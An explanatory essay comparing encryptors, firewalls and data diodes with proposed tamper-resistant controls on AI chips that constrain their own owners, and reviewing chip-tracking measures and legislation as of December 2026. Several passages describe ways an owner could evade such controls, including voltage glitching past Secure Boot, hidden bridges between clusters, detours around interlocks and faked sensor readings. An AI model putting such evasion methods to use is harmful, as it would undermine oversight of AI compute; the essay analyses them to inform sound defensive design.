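# Protecting the owner versus constraining the owner in inline security devices

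## Whom do encryptors, firewalls and data diodes protect, and from whom?

An inline security device sits on a communications link so that all traffic on the link must pass through it. Network engineers also call it a "bump in the wire". Network encryptors, firewalls and data diodes are the familiar kinds. Armies, companies and power plants buy them and install them at the edges of their own networks to keep outsiders from reading, altering or injecting data.

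Researchers in AI governance have proposed a similar device for AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run large AI models. It would also sit on a path that data has to take, but it would check the chip's owner against rules shaped partly by others, such as a regulator or the other parties to a treaty. The older devices have decades of practice behind them. Whether that practice can be applied wholesale to AI chips depends on whom the older devices protect, and from whom.

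### How the devices work

Two army bases exchange files over a line rented from a commercial carrier. Anyone with access to the carrier's equipment could copy the files, so each base puts an encryptor between its own network and the line. *Security Architecture for IP* (Kent and Seo, 2005) describes how such a device handles traffic under IPsec, the internet standard on which military network encryptors build. The device has a protected ("red") side, where data is readable, and an unprotected ("black") side, where it is not.

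A file from a clerk at one base reaches the red side as a series of packets, each carrying the addresses of the clerk's computer and a server at the other base. The encryptor looks up those addresses in a table of rules and, depending on the matching rule, drops the packet, lets it through unchanged, or protects it. To protect a packet, the encryptor encrypts all of it, including the addresses, adds a check value that will expose any alteration, and puts the result inside a new packet addressed to the encryptor at the other base. That encryptor verifies the check value, decrypts the contents and passes the original packet into its own network, without the clerk noticing any of this. An eavesdropper at the carrier cannot read the traffic but can see that two encryptors are exchanging it and roughly how much, although padding and dummy packets can make the amount harder to estimate.

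Encryptors depend on keys, the secret numbers they use to encrypt and decrypt. The two encryptors need matching keys, and each direction of traffic has its own protected connection. Kent and Seo require support both for loading keys by hand and for automatic agreement between the devices. They also note that distributing keys is a form of access control, since a site without the right key cannot communicate with the others. Whoever hands out keys therefore has a good deal of power over the people who use the encryptors. The devices are ordinary commercial products, though closely regulated. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE Network Encryption* lists models from 100 megabits to 800 gigabits per second, with certification from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) for information up to Top Secret.

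A firewall leaves traffic readable and controls what may pass. In an office with a single internet connection, the administrator might write three rules: office computers may open connections to outside websites, outsiders may reach the company's public web server, and nothing else may cross. When a packet arrives, the firewall compares its source, destination and type of service with the rules. Many models check the rules from the top down and apply the first that fits. An employee's request for a web page goes out, and the firewall records the connection so that the answer can come back in. The last rule covers a stranger's attempt to reach the bookkeeper's computer, so the firewall drops it.

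Scarfone and Hoffman (2009) call this last rule "deny by default" in *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, written for the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and generally recommend it for traffic in both directions. They also note that a firewall works only on traffic it can inspect, so an encrypted connection that the rules allow may carry almost anything.

A data diode carries data in one direction only, according to NIST's glossary entry *Data Diode*, which follows the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023). Operational technology is the equipment that runs machinery such as turbines, valves and pumps. A power plant may want its head office to see turbine readings minute by minute without letting anyone reach the turbines from the head office or from anything connected to it. The plant puts a diode on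 the link so that data can leave the plant but not enter it. In a common construction, the plant's half of the device contains a light source and the office's half contains only a light sensor, with one optical fibre between them, so no signal can travel back, whatever software runs at either end.

Some administrators set up a firewall with the same one-way rule, but they could later undo it, as could an intruder with an administrator's password. *Building a Resilient World*, from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, gives this as the main difference between the two, since a diode's hardware cannot be reprogrammed for two-way traffic. The diode is less convenient for the plant, because the head office cannot even acknowledge that a reading has arrived, and the turbine's manufacturer cannot log in over that link to repair anything.

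### Owner, operator, rule-maker, holder

Each of these devices involves four roles, and one organisation may fill several of them. The owner has bought the equipment and controls the place where it is installed. The operator runs it from day to day, usually on the owner's behalf. The rule-maker sets the rules that the device enforces. The holder has physical possession of the device, lawfully or not, and could open it. In the power plant, the utility company is the owner, its control engineers are the operators, and its security department is the rule-maker. The holder is normally one of the engineers, but could be a burglar.

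The table compares the three devices with an interposed AI chip control of the kind that Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. This control is a small processor on the chip's data path, inside a protective casing, that checks how people use the chip.

| Device | Owner | Rule-maker | Whom the rule-maker fears | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
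| Encryptor between two bases | The armed service | The service's command and, above it, a national key authority | Eavesdroppers and forgers on the line | The units at both ends, under the key authority's rules |
| Office firewall | The company | The company, through its administrators | Intruders from the internet and, to a lesser degree, the company's own staff | The company's administrators (passwords, plus encryption keys if the firewall links branch offices) |
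| Power plant's data diode | The utility company | The utility company, by choosing which way the diode points | Intruders who would send commands to the plant | Nobody: one-way flow needs no keys |
| Interposed AI chip control (proposed) | An AI developer or cloud company | A set of stakeholders who must approve any change of rules, such as a regulator or several states | The owner | The device itself, in a casing meant to keep the owner out |

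For the encryptor, the firewall and the diode, the owner and the rule-maker are either the same organisation or part of the same chain of command. For the chip control, the two roles are separate. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the device would accept new rules only after enough stakeholders on a preset list had authorised them. The owner might be on that list, but could not change the rules alone.

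### What operators do unasked

Kent and Seo add a caveat to their specification that applies well beyond encryptors. The security of a network also depends on its personnel, on physical protection and on procedures, and sloppy management or a poor source of random numbers can undo good cryptography. This part of the work falls to the operators. No engineer has to design the device so as to compel them, because they and their employer want it to succeed. Their chores come down to five:

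- Operators close the other paths. An organisation may intend to have a single entry to its network, but Scarfone and Hoffman report that people in many organisations set up further entries ad hoc, often against policy. Malicious traffic that the main firewall would have stopped then comes in by the side door. The cure is a properly configured firewall at every entry point, and only somebody with the run of the building can find them all.
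- They guard the room. Scarfone and Hoffman want the firewall in a physically secure room, with management access during installation for nobody but the administrator who is doing the work. Armed forces do more for encryption equipment. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) contains construction specifications for storage vaults, and a defence inspection checklist in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026) gives the reason: improper storage can lead to the loss or compromise of devices and keys. (COMSEC is short for communications security.)
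- They load the keys, replace them, and destroy the old ones. The Navy manual provides for regular, irregular and emergency replacement, and it has a chapter section on destruction methods alone.
- They install updates. Scarfone and Hoffman expect administrators to patch the firewall before it goes into service and whenever the vendor releases a fix, to review the rules periodically, and to keep reading the logs.
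- They report losses. Much encryption equipment is not secret in itself, yet under NIST's definition of a *controlled cryptographic item (CCI)* the military still tracks it through a system of accountability. A U.S. Air Force instruction requires units to report security incidents involving such equipment or its keys to the director of the NSA and to the authority in charge of the key, among others. Use of a key that somebody has already compromised is one of its examples of a reportable incident.

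When someone reports a lost encryptor, the other users on the network can change their keys, which makes the device nearly useless to whoever has it. The report depends on the honesty of the person who lost the device. A unit may be embarrassed to report the loss, but it does not want the enemy to read its traffic.

A recent product suggests how heavily ordinary encryptors depend on careful handling and accounting. *High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor Receives NSA Certification*, from Defense Advancement, describes a small TACLANE model for information up to Secret that is not a controlled cryptographic item. It needs less handling and accounting than other encryptors of its class, and is marketed for high-risk places where troops may have to leave equipment behind. The manufacturer had to design a separate device and have it certified for situations where the usual care might lapse.

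### Why the protection is only mostly against outsiders

Firewalls also restrict the people behind them. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend that organisations filter outgoing as well as incoming traffic, and that most of them route staff web traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that can log it, block dangerous content and detect other activity disguised as web browsing. They also suggest an internal firewall to keep employees in other departments out of the accounting database. For laptops, they favour centrally managed personal firewalls and advise buyers to ask whether administrators can stop everyone else from changing the settings.

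They define the "protected side" of a firewall as the side towards which checked traffic moves, so when a firewall checks what employees send out, its protected side is the one facing the internet.

An office firewall already has to guard against some of the people near it, and they have some of the advantages that an AI chip's owner would have. An employee can take a company laptop home and tamper with it all weekend. Scarfone and Hoffman note that an attacker who gains administrator-level privileges on a computer can disable or bypass the firewall running on it. A company can withhold those privileges from its staff because it owns the laptop, but the owner of an AI chip has them from the start.

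Data diodes can also constrain insiders. Armed forces use them between networks of different classification. A diode that points into the secret network lets data enter but stops anyone inside from sending documents out over that link. A spy could still take documents out another way, such as on a memory stick, and guards at the exit would have to catch that.

Users of military encryptors are bound by even stricter rules. The Navy derives the policies in its manual from those of the NSA and other national authorities, and they apply to everyone in the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Coast Guard and the Military Sealift Command who needs access to the material. A ship's captain cannot set them aside as excessive. Breaches can lead to prosecution under the espionage laws. Audit teams inspect the accounts, and for some material the Navy requires "two-person integrity", meaning nobody may have access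 alone. The rule makes sense only if the Navy expects that one of its own people may sometimes be careless or disloyal.

The five chores are therefore "unasked" in a limited sense. A communications clerk locks the safe partly because of an order, but the order comes from the clerk's own side, and the clerk's shipmates are among those who would suffer if the key leaked. The NSA and a ship's crew may disagree about paperwork, but both want the encryptor to keep working.

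In both the office and the ship, whoever makes the rules also controls the site. A company's security department can enter the server room, count the machines, remove an unauthorised modem and ask for the dismissal of whoever installed it. The Navy can do all that and also prosecute. Their equipment does not have to withstand an operator who has a laboratory, unlimited time and the owner's permission, because the rule-maker can prevent any operator from having these.

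Requirements imposed by outsiders come closest to breaking this pattern. Scarfone and Hoffman mention that the payment card industry's data security standard specifically requires firewalls, and card companies do not run the shops that accept their cards. But the firewall does not enforce this requirement on the merchant, whose own administrators still write its rules, know its passwords and could switch it off.

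### Casings, signatures and the reversal

A rule-maker who cannot enter the site has to get assurance from the device itself. Engineers have developed two kinds of casing and one kind of message for this. A tamper-evident casing keeps traces of any opening or alteration for an inspector to find later. The simplest example is a numbered seal. A tamper-responsive casing has sensors that detect an intrusion and trigger a reaction, such as erasing the keys or permanently disabling the device.

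Makers of cryptographic processors have used secure casings for decades. At the time of their report, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the U.S. government's standard for such hardware. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM model, and they thought it unclear how well the four would resist state-backed attackers.

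Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The device holds a secret key in memory that is hard to read from outside. When it starts, it records which software has loaded and signs the record with that key. A distant party with the matching public key can then check that the record comes from a genuine device and that nobody has altered it on the way. The signature is trustworthy only if the casing protects the key, because an attacker who extracts the key can sign any record and the distant party will see nothing wrong.

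*Monitoring Systems* (Anderson, 2001), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, contrasts a bank vault's alarm with an electricity meter. The alarm is well protected against tampering, at least by outsiders, because the bank guards its own vault. The meter usually hangs on the premises of the customer, who has a motive to make it read low. Both are monitoring devices and may contain similar parts, but the bank will repair a failed alarm, while the customer may be pleased when the meter fails.

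A firewall and an interposed chip control can sit in the same position on the wire. Petrie and Aarne examine the network interface controller, which links a chip to the rest of the data centre, as one candidate for the chip control. Current models carry up to 800 gigabits per second, the same as the fastest TACLANE encryptors. But a firewall enforces the rules of the party that controls the room, or of somebody who can give that party orders, and that party loses when the firewall fails. A chip control would enforce rules on the party that controls the room, on behalf of others who cannot simply enter it, and the controlling party might gain if the control failed.

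## What changes when the device must constrain its owner?

Petrie and Aarne call their proposed chip control a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Apart from a prototype that measures power consumption, it exists only on paper. They hoped a version could go into large data centres by 2027. Their report describes the design part by part, so it helps show what a rule-maker has to build when the owner has physical access to the device and may want it to fail.

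For example, an AI company might promise its government to use no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train any one model. The company owns the chips and the building that houses them.

### The parts of the design

Petrie and Aarne call the small processor in the chip's casing the guarantee processor. It gathers measurements of the chip's work, checks them against the agreed rules and signs a certificate stating the result. The company can pass on the certificate without revealing its code, data or model. The measurements might come from the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters or power draw. Petrie and Aarne would combine several, because a cheating owner would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

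An owner who tampers with the chip can also make it misreport its work, so the guarantee processor could redo a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the processor enough computing power to match one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, about half a per cent of the chip's total. They would publish the processor's design, partly because owners may fear a hidden backdoor, and let auditors compare the design with scans of randomly chosen devices.

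The casing a device needs depends on what the company promises. If the company only has to prove what it did last year, a tamper-evident casing is enough, since an inspector who finds it open will distrust the certificates. If the government needs to be sure about next year, finding a broken casing afterwards is too late, so the device has to disable the chip before an intruder can disable the controls. Petrie and Aarne describe a fine conductive mesh in the casing's walls, whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it, and a battery that keeps the sensors running when the power is off. On detecting a breach, the device could discharge capacitors into the chip to burn out its circuits, or ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface. Another method scatters thousands or millions of one-time switches through the chip, which would make it useless once thrown, but the manufacturer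 would have to build them in from the start.

In the strongest version of the design, the guarantee processor is an interlock that all data and instructions must pass through on their way into the chip. It can record them or hold them back. The rule-maker then needs to know little about the inside of the chip, which manufacturers generally keep secret. But the interlock has to keep up with the traffic, which gets heavier closer to the chip. Petrie and Aarne give figures for Nvidia's H100, an older chip than Blackwell.

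| Data path | Traffic per second | Computing power needed to encrypt it, as a share of the chip's own |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | about 3 terabytes | about 11% |
| Between neighbouring chips (Nvidia's NVLink) | 900 gigabytes | about 3% |
| Towards the wider network (PCIe) | 128 gigabytes | about 0.5% |

The last column is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Encrypting one byte and protecting it against alteration takes roughly 75 simple operations, and an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ of those per second. For NVLink that gives 900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵), or a little over 3 per cent of the chip's capacity. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce this share. Petrie and Aarne guess that an added cost becomes a significant burden at 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, at 5 per cent if regulations require the device, and at 20 per cent if it has high-level support.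 If the two sets of percentages are roughly comparable, only the outermost path has an overhead low enough to encrypt without a legal requirement.

### Clusters, counting and updates

Training a large model occupies thousands of chips, and each chip taken alone seems to be doing ordinary matrix arithmetic. To hold the company to its promise, the guarantee processors have to control which chips work together. They would do so by forming an encrypted cluster:

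1. The company declares which chips will send data to which.
2. The guarantee processor beside each chip reads the declaration and lists the recipients of its own chip's data.
3. It obtains the recipients' public keys, either from a table on the device or from an outside authority, which approves the connections and may limit their speed or duration.
4. It generates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each approved recipient and sends the copies out.
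5. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the sender's data.

A chip that the company has left out of the declaration receives only data it cannot read. Two military encryptors set up their connection in a similar way, but the army that owns them may read its own traffic, whereas the company that owns every machine and cable in the chip cluster must not obtain the keys. The scheme's weak point is that each chip, to save effort, uses one session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks into a single device can read or forge the data of every chip that sends to it.

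Inside the closed cluster, the interlocks can count operations. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The interlocks instead attach a list to each message, with a separate figure for every chip that contributed. A's interlock keeps the highest figure for each chip and adds them to get the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

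The company could still try to get around the limit by stopping just short of it, saving the partly trained model and feeding it into a "new" training run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore have an auditor vouch for data from outside, or delay its use. With a three-month delay at each restart, training a model that needed 10²⁷ operations would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

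The rules will need to change as AI changes. The parties on the device's preset list approve each change by signing it, and a small adjustment within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system. Requiring several signatures, say three out of five, keeps any one government from tightening the rules by itself.

The signatures do not make the company install anything. If the device only issues certificates, that hardly matters, because each certificate states which rules it covers. For enforcement, Petrie and Aarne add a licence, a signed permission that must be renewed regularly for the chip to keep working. Each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the device may still run. A company with a three-month licence could ignore an update for three months. Shorter licences would shorten that delay but give the operators more work. For data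 centres without an internet connection, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode that lets licences in and nothing out.

### Who the adversary is

How strong these protections must be depends on who wants to defeat them. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to stay undetected, while an overt one breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne consider four uses for the device.

| Use | Adversary | Covert or overt | What the adversary can bring |
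|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | AI companies | Covert | A few trusted employees, purchased knowledge of software flaws |
| Verifying a treaty | States | Covert | Perhaps hundreds of specialists, and possibly a part in designing the device |
| Enforcing a treaty | States | Either | Perhaps thousands of experts, working on the whole stock of chips |
| Defending the owner's own models | Outsiders and rogue employees | Usually covert | Whatever it takes to break one device |

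In the domestic case, Petrie and Aarne expect a company to fear whistleblowers and so limit any cheating to a small group. The group might tamper with a few chips and report them lost, or exploit a software flaw that it could later claim was accidental. Their example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. The case supports their worry about companies better than their reliance on whistleblowers, since dozens of people is a large group to keep a secret.

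A state has more people and better tools. If it helps to design or manufacture the device, it could also secretly add a weakness, such as a casing that one particular kind of laser attack can breach. Petrie and Aarne think such weaknesses may be very difficult to rule out. If the device only verifies compliance with a treaty, the state at least has to hide what it is doing from inspectors and foreign intelligence services. A state that announces it is leaving the treaty need not hide anything. Other governments would learn nothing new from a broken seal, so only a device that disables the chip would be useful.

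Only the last of the four uses resembles the encryptor's job, because there the adversary is a thief who wants the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the owner wants the device to work. A thief may need to break only one device, whereas a company or state trying to escape a limit on training has to unlock thousands of chips or more. A control on the owner can therefore still work after a few break-ins, provided that unlocking each further chip takes real effort.

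For each of these uses, Petrie and Aarne want enough security to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, but they do not ask for perfect security.

### What the owner controls

In the first three uses, the rule-maker loses one after another of the advantages that the buyer of a firewall takes for granted.

The most obvious change is that the potential attacker has physical control of the device. An owner can take a chip to a laboratory, ruin it, learn from the failure and start on the next one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, lists protection against physical attack by well-resourced actors, potentially including states, among the open challenges. Some engineers set the problem aside. In *Hardware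 Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, for example, Ma and Forzani (2026) assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware.

The owner also controls the device's power supply. Chips with Secure Boot run only firmware (built-in control software) signed by the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne describe a common way around this, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat important steps and compare the results. If a licence covers a number of working cycles and the device has no reliable clock, control of the power also lets the owner secretly leave chips idle and save the unused cycles for later.

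Cooling and repairs give the owner reasons to reach into the casing. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the casing's walls have to let out either air or the heat from a liquid circuit. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling any air openings with metallised foam that leaves no straight line of sight to the inside. Chips also need repair or replacement when they break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults accounted for 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Any repair that requires opening a casing may serve as cover for tampering, but if the casings stay shut, the manufacturer has to seal in spare chips that can take over from broken ones.

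A network administrator would close any path that bypasses the device, but a chip owner might add one on purpose, for example by hiding a bridge between two clusters that are supposed to be separate. An interlock can also miss traffic because of where it is placed. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it on the network interface controller, a separate card, because an outside manufacturer could replace the card without redesigning the chip. But in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 Blackwell chips exchange data through separate NVLink switches, and that traffic does not pass through the card. An interlock on the card could try to compensate by reading the chip's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to fake the readings.

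Chips without such a device are the biggest loophole. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the device into all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. An owner could therefore do the forbidden training on unmodified hardware for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Finally, the owner decides what to report, and doesn't have the navy clerk's reason to report a lost device. A company that has opened a chip may claim that it burned out. To protect confidential data, Petrie and Aarne propose that every device regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody investigate any device that stops sending it. The same system could be used to check on owners, but if hardware fails as often as it did at Meta, inspectors would have to investigate many devices that had simply broken.

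### The owner as messenger

A rule-maker cannot rely on sending a chip a command to stop, because the owner may have moved it to an unknown place, shielded it from radio signals and disconnected it from the internet. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore makes stopping the default. The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block has an allowance that is zero when the power comes on and drops by one with each operation the block permits. Whenever the allowance is zero, the block does not perform some small task the chip depends on, such as steering data left or right.

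To refill its allowance, a block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. Somebody has to carry the nonce to the licensing authority, and Petrie expects this to be the chip's owner in most cases. The authority signs a licence valid only for that nonce, and the owner carries the licence back. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.

The messages pass through the owner, the party they are meant to restrain. The owner can read, delay or lose them, but cannot forge a licence without the authority's private key. An old licence will not work either, because the block is now using a new nonce. The blocks hold only the matching public key, so they contain no secret to extract. An owner who loses the messages loses the use of the chip, and so has a good reason to deliver them.

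A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up around half a per cent of an H100, which has 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie's main aim is to stop a clandestine project with a budget of a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Stopping a state that works openly is a more ambitious goal. The paper reports no trial on real silicon. Petrie also acknowledges that getting about 10 kilobytes of nonces out of the data centre is a practical difficulty. A data diode that only lets licences in would block them, and the owner of an isolated data centre may not want to open any path out.

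### What confidential computing claims

Some chips already on sale have a feature, confidential computing, that partly constrains whoever runs the machine. It lets a customer rent a computer and process data that the cloud company's software should not be able to read. It relies on a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, and on attestation, a signed statement of which software the machine has loaded. A regulator could use the same feature to get a record of how a company trained a model, with signatures the company would find hard to fake.

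When Petrie and Aarne looked at Nvidia's version in April 2025, it was an early release that worked on only one server at a time, and Nvidia did not claim that it was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. They add that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in trusted execution environments that an attacker can exploit without opening the machine. Even if the environment is never broken, the owner can run other software on the same chip without keeping any record. Petrie and Aarne think the system may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it, but probably not for use against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted access.

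### Where things stand in December 2026

The measures closest to adoption require much less than any of these designs. They concern where chips are located, because smugglers have been taking advanced chips to China through third countries in breach of US export rules.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* describes as software for customers who want to monitor the health of their chips. It can also give the chips' approximate location. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use the software so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Fleet Intelligence covers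 more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The providers must deploy the software themselves, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties will apply.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would give such controls the force of law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which may differ from the final text. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that leave the country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic audits at the buyer's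 site. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, because an owner who expects an audit has time to move things. A Reuters overview of the pending bills, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

By 4 December the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved adding it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

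In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for rough location.

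A location signal relies less on the owner's honesty than an audit or a company's own statement does. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can slow the reply down, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. To fake a nearby chip, the owner would need the secret key stored inside the real one. The owner can, however, disconnect the chip from the network without telling anyone.

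A chip in an approved country may still be used by the wrong customer. Some Chinese companies rent computing power in overseas data centres, which Congress is addressing in a separate bill. The Chip Security Act also would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip after finding it, as the news site Infobae points out. Foster has announced a stricter bill for next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

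All of these measures need something from the owner, but they differ in what happens when the owner refuses.

| Measure | What the owner has to do | If the owner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Install the software and keep it running | The chip goes on working; Nvidia has disclosed no penalty |
| Company statement | Tell the truth | The chip goes on working until somebody checks |
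| Site audit | Admit the auditors and leave the chips in place | The refusal arouses suspicion, but the chip goes on working |
| Location signal | Keep the chip connected | The chip falls silent but goes on working |
| Operating licence, as Foster plans | Obtain a licence for the chip | The chip should stop, if the owner cannot tamper with the check |

Only the licence penalises refusal without further action by the government or Nvidia. It also gives the owner the strongest motive to attack the chip. Foster has not yet introduced a bill that would specify how well the check must withstand such attacks.

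## Which lessons from inline security devices survive the change?

Some of the rules engineers developed for encryptors and firewalls hold no matter who owns the equipment. Others work only if an operator carries them out, and the owner of a licensed chip may prefer not to. To tell the two kinds apart, it helps to ask why engineers adopted each rule and whose cooperation they were relying on.

### Every path goes through the device

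The most general rule predates the firewall. Around 1970, the U.S. Air Force wanted computers that could hold both classified and unclassified files and serve many people at once, from terminals in secure and unsecured places. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the Air Force, described what engineers now call a reference monitor, a part of the system that allows or denies every attempt by a person or program to open a file or use a piece of equipment. Nobody should be able to alter or bypass it, and it should be small enough to analyse and test completely.

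James Anderson assumed hostile users. Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent*, a short account of his work, quotes his phrase "malicious user threat", meaning somebody who exploits flaws in a system's design or programming. That user sat at a terminal on a computer the Air Force owned, whereas an AI company subject to a chip control may be both the hostile user and the owner of the machine room.

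The rule exists because a check has no effect on traffic that goes around it, whether or not the operator is willing. Older devices left the operator to find and close the ways around them. O'Gara and colleagues describe a detour that needs no extra cable. If a control limits traffic on the fast links between chips, the owner can send data through the slower connection to the server's main processor, and from there to other chips. They suggest adding delay to that connection to make the detour less useful.

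A few open paths can undo a control on a whole cluster. In one common way of training a model, groups of chips work on different batches of data and regularly average their proposed adjustments to the model. O'Gara and colleagues point out that two officially separate clusters could train together in this way by passing the averages through a small number of tampered devices. The owner would have to break only those few devices, whereas a licence on every chip would force the owner to break every chip.

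Designers may be tempted to loosen the rule when an interlock is too slow to encrypt everything. For that case, Petrie and Aarne propose checking a sample. The sender attaches a signature to every block of data, but only some signatures are genuine, and the devices share a secret schedule of which ones. The receiver checks a random portion of the genuine ones. An owner who alters a block cannot tell whether the receiver will check it, and one who alters many will probably get caught. That might be enough to protect a running count of operations, but it would not keep an unapproved chip out of a cluster, because the data travels unencrypted and any chip can read it.

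### A small core, apart from what it checks

People cannot examine a whole operating system line by line, so Weissman, in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, wanted one shared computer's security controls isolated in a portion that people could check for correctness. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included "economy of mechanism" among their design principles, meaning that the design should be simple and small. Both rules guard against designers' mistakes, so neither depends on a friendly operator.

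A hostile owner is another reason to keep the core small. The owner may search for mistakes more patiently than an outside attacker would, and the rule-maker and the owner may each suspect the other of planting something in the device. Both will want to examine the device, which is practical only if it is small.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to build trust in the processor besides publishing its design. Designers could use reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure might make a hidden alteration easier to spot. Or they could buy three processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and use the majority result. Petrie and Aarne caution that the extra suppliers may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

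Separation protects the checking part from faults in the part it checks. If a chip counted its own operations and nothing else verified the count, an owner who altered the chip would also alter the count. But separation also makes it easier to feed the checking part false readings. Petrie and Aarne consider the secure control module, a plug-in card for managing a server, which data centre staff could replace easily. Because the card is off the main data path, an attacker may be able to feed it false readings. This would be much harder with a processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip, but auditors would have trouble examining that processor among the manufacturer's secret circuits. Their compromise is a dedicated block within the chip, with its own auditors and a separate design that the manufacturer publishes.

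### Distrust of anything outside the casing

An army doesn't trust the line outside its base, but it can leave traffic inside the base unencrypted because it guards the base. With AI chips, the line is still untrusted, but the trusted area is only the inside of a casing. The owner's servers, storage, cables and network switches are all untrusted.

Some network switches do arithmetic on data as it passes through, such as adding up figures from many chips, which reduces traffic. They cannot do this when the data is encrypted, so Petrie and Aarne conclude that these switches would also need guarantee processors to decrypt the data, do the arithmetic and encrypt the result.

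A larger casing would bring more of this equipment onto the trusted side. Petrie and Aarne consider casings around a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several chips, a rack or, as an extreme case, an entire data centre. Larger casings are probably quicker to design because they need not fit closely around each chip. But an attacker who breaches the casing reaches every chip inside, and the more chips it holds, the sooner one of them will fail and give somebody a reason to open the casing.

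### Chores that need a willing operator

Guards work for the owner and keep strangers away from equipment. They still help against thieves who want a company's models, but they don't help a rule-maker who fears the company, and they may get in the rule-maker's way. The rule-maker has to rely instead on the casing and on inspectors the owner has agreed to admit. Protection also has to start earlier, since somebody could tamper with a chip on its way to the customer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the casing's sensors powered during shipment, much as hauliers keep some goods refrigerated.

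Sites load their own encryption keys because their staff are there and want the keys to stay secret. An owner who loads the key into a chip control can keep a copy and put it in an imitation device. In *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, Ross Anderson (1998) anticipated this problem with the devices that record truck drivers' speed and working hours. He could not see how anyone would safely load a different key into each one when cheats were paying the fitters. One supplier had proposed putting the same key in every sensor, so a single leak would have exposed them all.

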